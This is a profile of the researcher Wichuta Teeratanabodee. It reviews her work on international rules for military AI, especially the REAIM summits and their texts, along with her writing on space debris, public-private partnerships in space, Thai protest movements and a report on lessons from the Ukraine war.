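# Wichuta Teeratanabodee: career and research on the governance of military technology

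## Education, posts and fields of research

Wichuta Teeratanabodee is a researcher in international politics who has written on rules for new military technology, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and the use of outer space, and on protest movements in Thailand. She was a Senior Analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a think tank and graduate school at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. By March 2025 she had left that post and was a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge. Her papers on military technology deal mostly with international rules and only partly with Southeast Asia's armed forces. The main exception is a report on the war in Ukraine that she wrote with two colleagues in January 2023.

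### The Military Transformations Programme

Her post was in the Military Transformations Programme of the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS), a research centre within RSIS. The programme dates from 2003 and studies how armed forces develop, adopt and use disruptive technologies. RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme* page lists three priorities. One is military innovation, which covers what AI, autonomous systems and quantum technologies might do for armed forces up to about 2040. Another is military-strategic competition, which covers the relative strengths and weaknesses of different militaries and the effect on regional stability. The third is governance and norms, which covers how militaries approach non-binding norms, arms control, multilateral talks and the application of international law to these technologies.

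Teeratanabodee researched "norms and governance for military technologies" at the programme, according to the author note to her *Public-Private Partnerships in Outer Space* (2025). Publications whose titles reflect this work include "Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain: Limitations and Proposed Pathways" (23 March 2023), a newspaper article on Japan and the clean-up of space junk (9 July 2023), and the 2025 working paper. The Ukraine report is closer to the other two priorities.

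Teeratanabodee's colleagues Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu published several IDSS papers on the governance of military AI in 2024 and 2025. Judging by the titles, her March 2023 paper is the earliest on rules for military AI in RSIS's list of selected 2023–2024 publications from the programme.

### Career record

Most public information about her career comes from short author notes published with her articles, few of which are dated. The earliest seems to be on Fulcrum's *Wichuta Teeratanabodee* page. Fulcrum is the commentary site of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore research institute that specialises in Southeast Asia. The note describes her as a former research intern in the institute's Thailand Studies Programme who was finishing an MSc in Strategic Studies at RSIS. All three articles on the page are from 2021, so she was probably near the end of the degree that year or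 soon after.

By March 2023 she was a Senior Analyst at RSIS. On 24 March 2025, RSIS published her working paper on space. Its author note describes the RSIS post in the past tense, confirms her MSc and says she was pursuing a PhD in Cambridge's Department of Politics and International Studies. She therefore left RSIS between those dates, possibly well before the paper appeared. In July 2026, the programme's staff list named four staff members and a visiting fellow, but did not include her.

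The notes do not include her first degree, the month she joined RSIS or the subject of her doctoral thesis. The thesis could plausibly be in either of her two fields. The Cambridge note dates from March 2025, so it is unclear whether she is still a student there.

### The workshop and report on the war in Ukraine

On 22 and 23 November 2022, nine months after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Military Transformations Programme held a workshop under the title "Future Conflicts – Lessons Learned from Ukraine". The organisers thought that analysts had drawn lessons from the war almost entirely for Western and Russian readers, and had nearly ignored Asian armies. They put three questions to the workshop, which RSIS sets out in its summary of the resulting report:

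- How is the character and conduct of war changing, on the evidence of the fighting so far?
- How might the lessons of the war show up in military competition around the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait?
- Are there specific lessons for the modernisation plans of militaries in Northeast and Southeast Asia?

RSIS published the report in January 2023 (it gives both the 23rd and the 25th as the date) and credits it jointly to Richard Bitzinger, Teeratanabodee and Michael Raska. Bitzinger was a visiting senior fellow in the programme and Raska was its coordinator at the time of the workshop. RSIS does not say who wrote which part, so the report's judgements cannot fairly be attributed to Teeratanabodee alone. In the summary, the three write in their own voice that the invasion had exploded the myth that Russia had successfully modernised its armed forces over the previous decade or so.

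RSIS's *Future Conflicts* (2022), a short account of the event, describes five panels by topic but attributes no position to any named speaker. The first two panels covered the changing character of war, including the role of new technology, and a net assessment of the conflict from Russian, Ukrainian and other European viewpoints.

The panel on Northeast Asia covered China, Japan and South Korea. Its speakers discussed what the war might mean for military rivalry over Korea and Taiwan, the chances of security partnerships with the West, and the role of new technologies, especially AI, in conflict. The Southeast Asian panel covered Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam and the wider region. Its speakers talked more about suppliers and budgets. They discussed what the United States, Russia and China each contribute to defence modernisation, how the war might affect military planning, and what it could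 mean for the South China Sea dispute. A closing panel looked at the future of East Asia as a whole. These topics come from the agendas, which don't show whether the speakers agreed on anything.

For actual recommendations on Southeast Asia, the clearest statement is a paper by Bitzinger, "The Russia-Ukraine War: Lessons for Southeast Asia", which RSIS published on 13 January 2023. It draws on the workshop's presentations and discussions but carries his name only, and Teeratanabodee may or may not share its conclusions. (Raska wrote the companion paper on Northeast Asia, dated a day earlier.)

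Bitzinger's premise is that large conventional wars still happen, which he thinks some policy elites in the region had stopped believing. He thinks a regional conflict is increasingly likely, either over the South China Sea or as a spillover from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Armed drones had proved effective for both Russia and Ukraine, so he advises Southeast Asian militaries to use them more and to develop doctrine, training and tactics for countering enemy drones. He also suggests that they consider AI-powered "smart weapons", cyberwar capabilities and "perhaps even hypersonic weapons", within the limits set by tight budgets and gaps in training.

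The other military lesson, in Bitzinger's account, is that Russia's over-centralised command proved disastrous, while Ukrainian officers on the ground could make quick decisions themselves. Southeast Asian militaries would struggle to copy this, because ground forces dominate them and their services are still poor at operating together. This looks harder than adopting drones, since a government can buy drones much faster than it can teach an army to delegate. Ukraine is also mainly a land war between large armies, whereas both of the conflicts Bitzinger fears would take place largely at sea, and he does not work out which lessons would still apply.

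According to Bitzinger, Russia had been the region's leading arms supplier, with 80% of its sales going to Vietnam. Indonesia had cancelled a US$1.14 billion order for Su-35 fighters and the Philippines had withdrawn from a US$250 million helicopter contract, partly because of the threat of American sanctions and partly because Russian weapons had performed badly. Even so, he did not expect the region to give up Russian arms altogether, because they come without political conditions and Russia had let Malaysia pay for major purchases in palm oil.

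### Thai politics and social movements

Outside military technology, Teeratanabodee's interests are youth politics, Thai politics and social movements in Asia, according to an undated author note on New Mandala, a website about Southeast Asian politics. She shares the note with Jeerapat Prommongkol, an independent researcher who works on the Thai pro-democracy movement. Teeratanabodee is listed in the note as a Senior Analyst at RSIS, so she evidently kept up these interests while working on military technology.

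Her writings on Thailand that carry a date are from 2021, earlier than any of her dated work on military technology. Their background is the wave of protests that began in 2020, after a court dissolved the progressive Future Forward Party. Protesters demanded Prime Minister Prayut Chan-ocha's resignation, a new constitution and, breaking a strong taboo, reform of the monarchy.

The longest of these pieces is Teeratanabodee's *Feminism and the pro-democracy cause in Thailand*, which ISEAS published on 16 July 2021. In it she follows two women, Fern and Sai, who joined the street protests to support democracy and found people there promoting many other causes. She draws on the Cornell scholar Tamara Loos, who sees the demonstrations as a way for young people to demand a right to nonconformity as well as reject royalism.

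Six weeks earlier, in *New Call Among Thai Youth* (Fulcrum, 2021), she had traced the rise of a Facebook group for Thais who wanted to move abroad. Its founder, a 29-year-old in the food and drink business, had lost trade because of abrupt Covid-19 restrictions that came without compensation. He also cited the courts' repeated refusal of bail to protesters. The group gained 500,000 members in two days and passed a million by the end of May. When the digital ministry threatened to investigate, the members renamed it "Let's move and shake our hips", declared it an exercise group, and continued as before.

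Teeratanabodee argues that the Facebook group differed in kind from earlier online campaigns because its members despaired of getting the change that those campaigns had wanted. She warns the government of either a generational brain drain or more anger at home. Her article documents the despair well, but the brain drain is more of a guess, since joining a Facebook group takes little effort and she offers no emigration figures. She concedes that the members may not represent most young Thais, but thinks their practical talk of visas and jobs suggests they were serious.

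Another article from that year, Fulcrum's *Thailand's No Sa-lim Shopping List*, is about protesters who had not given up. "Sa-lim" is slang for supporters of the government and the monarchy. From August 2020, a group of activists researched companies' political ties and published lists of products to boycott and "democracy-loving" substitutes. A related campaign asked people to avoid 7-Eleven every Wednesday because a company in the Charoen Pokphand (CP) Group, Thailand's largest conglomerate, runs the chain there.

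Teeratanabodee doubted that the boycott could do much economic damage. A shopper who leaves 7-Eleven for a small shop may still be paying CP, which owns Makro, one of the biggest wholesalers supplying small shops. Shopkeepers also prefer cheap or familiar brands to the recommended substitutes. She thought the campaign mattered more for spreading the idea that political change in Thailand also requires restructuring the economy. She cited Foodpanda as evidence of consumer power. The delivery app lost almost two million active users within a week after it insinuated that protesters were taking part in violence and terrorism. Foodpanda is probably a poor guide to the other companies on the list, because people can switch delivery apps in minutes but, by her own account of CP, can't avoid a wholesaler so easily.

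In Fulcrum's *Thailand's Hazy Problem* she turned from protest to law-making. Thailand had no law aimed specifically at air pollution, although haze returned every year. Since 2019 political parties, a business body and a civil society network had drafted four bills. The president of the House of Representatives classed the first three as "money bills", which affect the government's budget and, under the 2017 constitution, need the prime minister's endorsement before parliament can consider them. Prime Minister Prayut refused two and had not answered on the third. Teeratanabodee objects to the rule itself because nearly every law costs something, so the category can cover almost any bill and give the prime minister a veto over what parliament may debate. By January 2021 Prayut had declined at least 12 money bills and left 27 more pending, most of them from opposition parties.

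She also tentatively suggests that the budget was a pretext and that the real obstacle was big business, which stood to lose if citizens could sue polluters. Her evidence is circumstantial, and one detail she gives complicates it. The Board of Trade, which represents Thai business, had prepared one of the two bills that Prayut refused, and that bill included the right to sue. The other came from the Bhumjaithai Party, a member of his own coalition, so hostility to the opposition cannot explain those two refusals either. Her argument against the money-bill rule holds up whatever his motive was.

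## Her 2023 proposals for responsible military AI

In *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a short paper that RSIS published on 23 March 2023, Teeratanabodee assessed the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and suggested how the next one could do better. The Netherlands and South Korea had convened the summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February. Until then, talks between governments had concentrated on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The hosts wanted to cover other military uses of AI as well.

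Vestner and François-Blouin report in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* that about 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit. Teeratanabodee, who wrote about the summit, was also one of its speakers. RSIS lists her on a panel about AI in defence innovation, whose members also led a workshop on governance for policymakers.

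### The Call to Action

The summit ended with a non-binding text, the Call to Action. Vestner and François-Blouin count 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Teeratanabodee writes that "over 50" states endorsed it, including the United States, China, France, Germany, Japan and Singapore.

The version of the Call that REAIM (2023) published has 25 numbered paragraphs. The first 16 are mostly acknowledgements and general principles, and the last nine contain the requests. The endorsers invite states to learn more about military AI through research and training, to share good practices, and to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. They encourage companies to share their policies on responsible use, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy, and they invite researchers to propose practical solutions.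 None of the requests has a deadline or a reporting requirement.

Teeratanabodee points to a tension in the Call. Adopting AI too late may put a country at a military disadvantage, which she thinks is a particular worry at a time of "fierce strategic competition", but adopting it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause unintended harm. She also notes that the endorsers admit they cannot fully foresee the effects of military AI. She attributes this uncertainty partly to military decisions being spread across many people, and partly to the range of sectors that design, develop and deploy AI.

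The endorsers responded to this tension only by saying that states should share more lessons about reducing risk. That seems weak, because a government that delays a system for further testing puts itself at a disadvantage unless its rivals do the same. Teeratanabodee does not state this argument explicitly, but it is probably the best reason for the common plans she wants.

She says that her paper "is not meant to criticise the REAIM effort" and that she wants to help the next summit reach its full potential. This is slightly odd for a paper that lists three "key limitations", but her proposals are mild. She accepts a voluntary text and asks for a better one. Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, a blog post that grew out of another session at the summit, was much harsher. It argued that the vague idea of "responsible AI" lets each state decide what is responsible and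 could undermine efforts to agree on binding rules.

### The texts that followed

Later summits in Seoul (9–10 September 2024) and A Coruña, Spain (4–5 February 2026) produced two more non-binding texts, the Blueprint for Action and the Pathways to Action.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (2023) | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action (2024) | 61 | Yes | No |
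| Pathways to Action (2026) | 45 | No | No |

The Seoul figure comes from *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Only 35 of the 85 states present at A Coruña signed on the day, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later reached 45.

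Between the two summits, in September 2025, the Global Commission on REAIM published its report. The Dutch foreign ministry had launched this expert body at the 2023 summit. Its report is advice to governments and companies, so states did not endorse it.

These texts show how Teeratanabodee's ideas fared. Any similarity to her proposals is not evidence that her paper influenced them, since other people at The Hague were also asking for more specific measures.

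### Plans that others can check

Teeratanabodee's first criticism is that the Call contains no concrete plans. She acknowledges that even a non-binding agreement is hard to reach quickly, but she considers the issue urgent and doubts that inviting states to cooperate or write strategies is strong enough. South Korea was already preparing the second summit, so the delegates could have agreed on something to report back on there. She proposes that states draw up roadmaps towards responsible military AI for their own countries or regions, and that the next summit review their progress.

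The states in Seoul did not do this. In the Blueprint (REAIM, 2024), they "stress the importance" of national strategies and legislation but set no date for either. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, was more enthusiastic, telling Reuters that the participants were "getting more towards action" and that the text laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*). The text is less specific than he suggested, and it mentions testing protocols, legal reviews and oversight mechanisms mostly as matters for further discussion or encouragement.

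The version of the Pathways in REAIM (2026) is more practical. The endorsers call for audit trails, incident reporting, legal reviews of weapons and a national contact point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". An outsider could check whether a government has appointed one. But many of the verbs are soft ("consider", "encourage", "promote"), and governments do not have to report to the next summit. By Teeratanabodee's test, the plans are now more concrete but still not trackable.

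Her remedy also depends on the next summit taking place, a weakness that was hard to see in March 2023. The third summit slipped from late 2025 to February 2026 and closed with no word of a fourth. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, recounts that the uncertainty lasted until 19 June 2026, when Kenya announced a summit in Nairobi for April 2027. He also describes how the Biden administration set up three working groups in November 2024 under a separate American declaration on military AI, an effort that stopped when the administration changed a few months later. Any review of national roadmaps would need a more stable forum.

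Some evidence also suggests that loosely worded invitations achieve more than Teeratanabodee expected. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations that REAIM's organisers held in 2025 with help from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), where Afina works. Participants reported that the Call and the Blueprint had both informed national policies. They also attributed the emergence of many African strategies in 2024 and 2025 to an earlier round of consultations. These reports should be given less weight because governments were describing their own progress at meetings convened by REAIM's sponsors. The kind of review Teeratanabodee proposed would have shown what each government had done.

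### Telling kinds of military AI apart

Armed forces use AI for transport, logistics, decision support and weapons. Teeratanabodee finds the Call too broad and ambiguous to deal with this range. The uses differ in what they can do, how contentious they are and how they affect civilians, so rules for "killer robots" should differ from rules for logistics software. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. In paragraph 7 of the Call, the endorsers recognise a need to assess the risks of different applications, techniques and military contexts, although they don't distinguish any.

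She suggests that delegates outline possible scenarios and determine how contentious and how autonomous each use is, and how it might affect civilians and wider society. To take an example that is not from her paper, suppose an army uses a program to forecast how many spare parts a brigade will need next month. Few people would object to it, a supply officer can correct the figures before ordering anything, and a bad forecast mostly means too many parts or too few. The program would rank low on all three, and ordinary testing might be enough. An autonomous weapon would rank high on all three, because many states want to restrict or ban it, nobody approves each target, and a mistake can kill civilians before anyone can step in.

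Software that recommends targets to an officer is harder to classify. It formally has little autonomy because the officer decides, but an officer with only seconds to check may approve a bad recommendation and kill civilians. Teeratanabodee does not explain how to grade a system when the three measures give conflicting results. Delegates would have to settle that before using her scheme.

The Seoul summit moved some way towards her position. In paragraph 4 of REAIM's Blueprint, the endorsers name five possible "high impact" uses that deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Logistics appears in the introduction but not in this list. This roughly sorts the uses into two groups, although the endorsers did not set different rules for each. They were more specific about nuclear weapons, calling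 for human control over all actions critical to decisions on their use.

REAIM's Pathways omits both the list of high-impact uses and the passage on nuclear weapons. Its endorsers instead call for testing in proportion to a system's benefits and risks, and for a degree of human involvement that depends on the system's function and setting. This reasoning is close to Teeratanabodee's, but each government makes these assessments itself, so two armies could treat the same targeting software quite differently. The Global Commission did more to map the military uses of AI. Its chair, the former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun, writes in GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) that the report includes a matrix of military uses that "goes beyond autonomous weapons".

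### Who drafts the text

Teeratanabodee also criticises the Call as inconsistent because it repeatedly stresses the importance of involving companies, researchers and civil society, yet she reports that these groups took no part in discussing or drafting it. Companies that develop and test AI could have judged whether a plan was feasible, and non-governmental organisations could have raised human rights concerns that officials missed. She recommends that those present at the next summit help with the drafting. Her paper seems to be the only public account of who drafted the Call, and she does not explain how she knows.

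At the close of the Seoul summit, South Korean foreign minister Cho Tae-yul called the Blueprint "the combined wisdom of governments, academia, industry and civil society" (Cho, 2024, *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*). Afina describes a narrower process, in which South Korea, as host, used the 2024 regional consultations as material for the text. In her consultations, a few states said they had discussed a draft online before the summit, and a few others said they had first seen the text on arrival. If some governments had no chance to comment in advance, it is hard to believe that companies and campaign groups had a real share in the drafting, even if they contributed to earlier discussions.

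The Global Commission came much closer to what she wanted. According to GC REAIM, five of its commissioners formed the drafting committee, and an advisory group of 31 experts contributed. One of those experts was Michael Raska, her co-author on the Ukraine report, though this doesn't mean that her paper influenced the commission's work. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and ministries from six countries sent comments. No AI developer is listed among the organisations that commented, so the private-sector view of feasibility that Teeratanabodee asked for may still have been missing.

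The governments then included only two of the commission's five core recommendations in the Pathways, according to Harjani and Liu's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). One covers ethics and international law, and the other covers national policies that guarantee human responsibility. The governments left out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. Harjani and Liu attribute these omissions to nuclear-armed states' dislike of conditions on their arsenals and to the cost of new institutions.

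In the Pathways, the endorsers describe REAIM as "State-led" and leave it to future hosts to work with industry on practical guidance. Their choices suggest that outsiders who share in drafting may write a text that governments won't accept. The commission is only a partial test of shared drafting, because its members wrote first and governments chose afterwards, whereas Teeratanabodee wanted both groups to draft together.

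### Whether broad texts win more signatures

One objection to all three remedies is that a vaguer text gets more support. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR made this point in Seoul, where he called the Blueprint an incremental step. According to Lee, he told Reuters that by "going too fast, too soon," organisers ran a very high risk that many countries would not want to engage. Two facts fit this argument: China endorsed the modest Call but neither of the later texts, and support dropped to 45 states for the most practical of the three.

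But the Blueprint was more detailed than the Call and still won four more endorsements. The fall in endorsements in 2026 has other plausible causes. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that delegates in A Coruña said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Afina found that states had refused earlier texts for various reasons. Some Latin American and Caribbean states thought the Blueprint's wording on nuclear weapons might legitimise them, and wanted more on preventing risks. Other governments preferred to negotiate at the UN, or had too little time to get approval at home. Several had no national policy on military AI and did not want to endorse a text before they had one.

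The objection is therefore stronger against detailed common rules than against Teeratanabodee's roadmaps, which each government would write for itself. Afina's last reason could count for or against Teeratanabodee's proposal. Asking for a roadmap might discourage governments that have no policy from signing, or it might push them to write one, which would make it easier for them to sign later. Nobody has tried it, so it is hard to know which effect would be larger.

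In RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (January 2025), Harjani calls the Blueprint an important step forward but criticises its lack of implementation guidance, institutional backing and funding. He proposes working groups led by the five co-hosts of the Seoul summit, contributions from the endorsing states to expand the Global Commission's mandate, and a larger role for regional organisations.

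Harjani and Teeratanabodee both want states to follow up on what they endorse, but her paper doesn't address resources. Her proposed review would show that a poor country had not produced a roadmap, while his proposals might fund the staff to write it. This looks like a gap in her plan, given how many governments told Afina that they lacked expertise and settled policies. By July 2026, Harjani was also arguing that the summits should stop aiming mainly at outcome documents. Teeratanabodee, writing after the first summit, had assumed that a better document was the way forward.

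### Regional plans in Southeast Asia

Teeratanabodee's proposal allowed for regional roadmaps as well as national ones, although she did not discuss Southeast Asia in particular. The region's closest equivalent is a joint statement that the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted in Penang on 26 February 2025. The ministers commit themselves to using AI accountably and responsibly, to sharing lessons, training and research, and to narrowing the gaps in AI capability between members (ASEAN, 2025). They name an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. By Teeratanabodee's standards, the statement has much the same faults as the Call, because it does not set deadlines or milestones, distinguish between kinds of military AI, or mention autonomous weapons by name.

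Some of the wording is almost identical to the Blueprint's, including the principle that accountability and responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". Yet according to RSIS, only Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore had endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025. General phrases evidently spread more easily than endorsements, which is a point in favour of broad texts. A year later, the Philippines and Singapore were the only ASEAN members on the Spanish foreign ministry's list for the Pathways.

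Southeast Asian governments were also divided over autonomous weapons. In a December 2025 commentary for RSIS, Mei Ching Liu notes that only four states in the region (Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore) were full parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss these weapons. The Philippines supported a binding agreement but did not join a September 2025 statement calling for negotiations on one. Thailand, which attended only as an observer, joined the statement. Singapore, along with Australia, Britain and Canada, backed a more cautious statement that did not call for negotiations. Most of the other governments had not made their positions clear. The Lowy Institute's *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI* has since argued for a regional agreement, which is still only a proposal.

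With positions this far apart, an ASEAN roadmap would probably have to start with training and sharing information. Harjani expects ASEAN's preference for non-interference to make even shared work on legal reviews of weapons difficult. If governments went further, they would soon need the distinctions that Teeratanabodee asked for. Liu notes that the working definition of autonomous weapons in the UN talks might cover both the Palma guns that defend Vietnamese frigates at close range and the loitering munitions (drones that circle before they strike) that interest Indonesia and Malaysia. A gun that shoots down missiles at sea poses much less danger to civilians than a drone searching for targets near a town, even if both can select and engage a target without human intervention.

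## Her work on space debris and private companies in space

Teeratanabodee's writing on outer space also starts from the premise that international rules are weak. The main space treaties date from the 1960s and 1970s, when governments carried out nearly all launches. Most of what states have agreed since is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and norms that do not legally bind them. She examined this problem first in relation to debris in orbit and then in relation to the companies that governments increasingly rely on.

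### Debris and the case for Japan

In *Japan Can Be a World Leader in Cleaning Up Space Junk*, Teeratanabodee (2023) cited an estimate of nearly 170 million objects in orbit the size of a coin or smaller. The South China Morning Post published this commentary on 9 July 2023, and IDSS reissued it three days later. Objects this small move fast enough to destroy a satellite, and many are too small to track. In the worst case, each collision would create fragments that cause more collisions, until low Earth orbit became almost unusable for years.

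In 2022 China grabbed a long-inactive satellite and moved it to a "graveyard" orbit, about 300 km above geostationary orbit. Some observers saw this as a display of offensive capability, since a spacecraft that can seize a dead satellite could also seize a working one. Teeratanabodee thinks China's record added to the mistrust. In 2007 the country had tested an anti-satellite missile, allegedly creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris.

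She thought Japan was better placed to lead because it had advanced technology and a reputation for responsible behaviour. Its space agency, JAXA, was supporting the debris-removal company Astroscale and a project to clear debris with a satellite-mounted laser. Japan had also joined an American-led moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests like the one China carried out in 2007. She suggested that debris was a suitable speciality for Japan because the country is a leading space nation but people seldom rank it with the United States, Russia and China.

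This argument depends mainly on reputation, because Japan's technology is open to the same suspicion as China's. In RSIS's *Mitigating Risks to Space Sustainability* (2022), Teeratanabodee had noted reports that an Astroscale removal satellite could also target active satellites. She writes that Japan's efforts "have largely been welcomed", but does not say how China or Russia reacted.

Her advice to Japan partly addresses this. She wanted it to build confidence by cooperating with countries beyond its usual partners, promoting private partnerships, and connecting the JAXA-led Asia-Pacific space forum with similar bodies in other regions. She concluded that small and middle powers can have an outsize role in governing space. Japan is a somewhat favorable example because it has been building rockets since 1955, and a small state would find its diplomacy easier to copy than its space technology.

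Japan has since made technical progress. Astroscale (2026) reports that its ADRAS-J spacecraft came within 15 metres of a discarded rocket stage in 2024. A second spacecraft is due to launch between April 2027 and March 2028, capture the three-tonne stage and remove it from orbit. The launch date looks uncertain, as the news site Payload reported that the company providing the rocket had not yet reached orbit.

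Payload describes the JAXA programme as one for removing debris of Japanese origin, which avoids a legal difficulty. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a dead satellite still belongs to its owner and remains under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. Japan would presumably need Russia's permission to remove a Russian rocket stage, and its reputation would matter more in such a case.

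Japan's military plans may make such permission harder to get. In June 2026 its parliament voted to reorganise the air force as the Air and Space Self-Defense Force (Jiji Press, *Japan Enacts Bill to Rename ASDF to Air and Space SDF*, 2026). *Japan's move to rename ASDF, extend security scope into space* (Liu, 2026) cited Chinese experts who called the change a serious threat to other countries' peaceful use of space. This criticism is unsurprising, since Liu's newspaper, the Global Times, belongs to the Chinese state, but it still suggests that Japan's reputation is strongest among countries that were already friendly.

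### The 2024 paper on regulation

*Public-Private Partnerships for Outer Space* (Teeratanabodee, 2024) moves from debris to regulation in general. RSIS published this short paper on 15 August 2024, when Teeratanabodee was already a doctoral student at Cambridge. She argues that governments now depend on companies even for military work in space, while the treaties bind only states and many countries' own laws stop at licensing and registration. She thinks this leaves few enforceable restraints and raises the risk of military escalation.

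She uses Japan as her example of the gap. Japan pioneered debris removal, but no Japanese law expressly required anyone to remove debris, and companies faced no legal consequences for ignoring the official guidelines on limiting it.

She recommends that governments act through domestic law until the treaties are updated. They could require companies to submit detailed plans for limiting debris and for bringing down retired satellites or moving them to a graveyard orbit, and enforce this with "hefty fines". She sees such penalties as a step towards rethinking treaties that hold only states liable. She also wants states to tell each other about their military plans in space, to reduce the chance of miscalculation and an arms race. Companies might join these talks, although she is more tentative about this than she was about having them help draft rules for military AI.

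She does not discuss the problem that a government can fine only the companies under its control. If its rules are strict, some of those companies might move to a country with looser ones, and its satellites would still be exposed to debris from other countries. Domestic law is probably still the quickest option, but it would work much better if the main launching countries adopted similar rules at about the same time.

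Japan's parliament later amended the Space Activities Act in June 2026, mainly to regulate a wider range of launches, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). The bill also covered the servicing of objects in orbit, according to National Law Review's *Japan Shifts to Next‑Generation Space Transportation Regulation with Space Activities Act Amendment* (2026). Officials had previously licensed debris removal as a kind of satellite control, with the help of guidelines, according to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). The change could help a company such as Astroscale get a licence, but a licence does not oblige anyone to remove debris.

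Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty expressly forbids military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on celestial bodies, so Teeratanabodee is wrong to write in the 2024 paper that the treaties do not explicitly ban such bases. She correctly notes that the treaties do not ban placing conventional weapons in orbit, since the ban covers only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

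### The questions and method of the working paper

Teeratanabodee expanded the argument in *Public-Private Partnerships in Outer Space* (Working Paper 344, March 2025), which compares the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Japan, India and China. She asks what characterises partnerships in each country and how consistent national policies are with the treaties and soft law. She also asks where governments, armed forces and companies cooperate, how this affects defence, and how governments balance supporting companies with enforcing international norms.

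She takes her definition of a public-private partnership from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It is a long-term agreement under which a company delivers and funds a public service using a capital asset, and shares the risks with the government. Governments have used such contracts for roads, bridges and energy for decades. In space, the asset is hard to repair after launch, and governments supervise the work more closely because of its link with national security.

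She compares policies and regulations, mainly from the public sector's side, using official strategies, academic studies, news reports and law firms' guides. She reports no interviews of her own. She accessed most of her online sources in early 2024, so some passages were already a year old on publication. For example, she describes an Indian satellite launch as planned for "later this year", meaning 2024.

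### What she found in the six countries

The United States had more than half of the world's space companies in 2021 and, in her view, has the most developed partnerships. Since 2010 the civilian space agency NASA has worked with companies that carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but their spacecraft must first pass NASA's safety certification. The US Space Force, founded in 2019, wants to follow the same model. It also plans a reserve of commercial space services for use in a crisis, based partly on the Pentagon's arrangement with civilian airlines.

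Britain has the second-highest number of companies but a far smaller market. Its government therefore tells companies in advance which technologies the Ministry of Defence is likely to want. Her clearest example of a partnership is a plan begun in 1997, under which Paradigm Secure Communications would provide the British armed forces with satellite communications and could sell spare capacity to other customers. The government hoped to save about £500 million over the life of the contract.

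Russia, by contrast, renationalised its space industry between 2013 and 2016 and founded the state corporation Roscosmos. Private companies stayed marginal, and Western sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine made their position worse.

Japan and China have almost opposite problems. In Japan, technical knowledge of military space systems lies mostly with companies, partly because the constitution makes military programmes politically sensitive. The armed forces mainly buy services, and the space agency, JAXA, could not develop dual-use (civilian and military) technology until 2012. In China, most of the knowledge is in the public sector because the government dominated the field and opened it to private capital only in 2014. Private Chinese companies have had successes, such as LandSpace's methane-fuelled rocket, but they had support from the military and state-owned enterprises.

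India's government says it wants to be an "enabler" of private innovation. Its armed forces had signed five contracts with unnamed companies and were drafting four more, partly to reduce their dependence on foreign satellites for navigation and timing. Meanwhile, the commercial arm of India's space agency had chosen SpaceX, an American company, to launch a communications satellite.

Regulation was less advanced than the partnerships in most of these countries:

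| Country | Domestic rules, as Teeratanabodee describes them |
|---|---|
| United States | Among the most comprehensive in the world; bills on debris and on a single authority for new commercial missions were before Congress |
| United Kingdom | Proposals for variable liability limits, new insurance models and licence-fee refunds for sustainable companies |
| Russia | No discussion of rules for companies |
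| Japan | A 2008 basic law and a 2016 framework for launches and spacecraft control; debris guidelines without penalties |
| India | Underdeveloped, although India has signed the American-led Artemis Accords on space exploration |
| China | Rules on launches and registration only; a national space law planned |

Many of her examples do not fit the definition she starts with, though the British communications contract clearly does. She describes Japan's armed forces as mostly customers, and Japan's US$940 million fund for space start-ups looks more like a subsidy. This makes it hard to tell whether a country has more partnerships than its neighbours or just buys and subsidises more.

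### Innovation and national security

Teeratanabodee's first main concern is that dual-use technology creates tension between innovation and national security. A rocket that can launch a television satellite can also launch a military one. Governments turn to companies because they are cheaper, faster and more willing to take risks, but governments also want to control the technology because it is sensitive.

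Companies also have their own goals, such as Elon Musk's hope of using SpaceX to found a colony on Mars. They may work for several governments, which puts sensitive information at risk even when the countries are friendly, like India and the United States. An enemy may also attack them. As evidence, she cites Musk's statement in October 2022 that Russia was stepping up cyberattacks on SpaceX's Starlink satellite service in Ukraine. She expects companies to gain influence over governments in future wars, and perhaps to affect the course of a war by choosing whom to supply.

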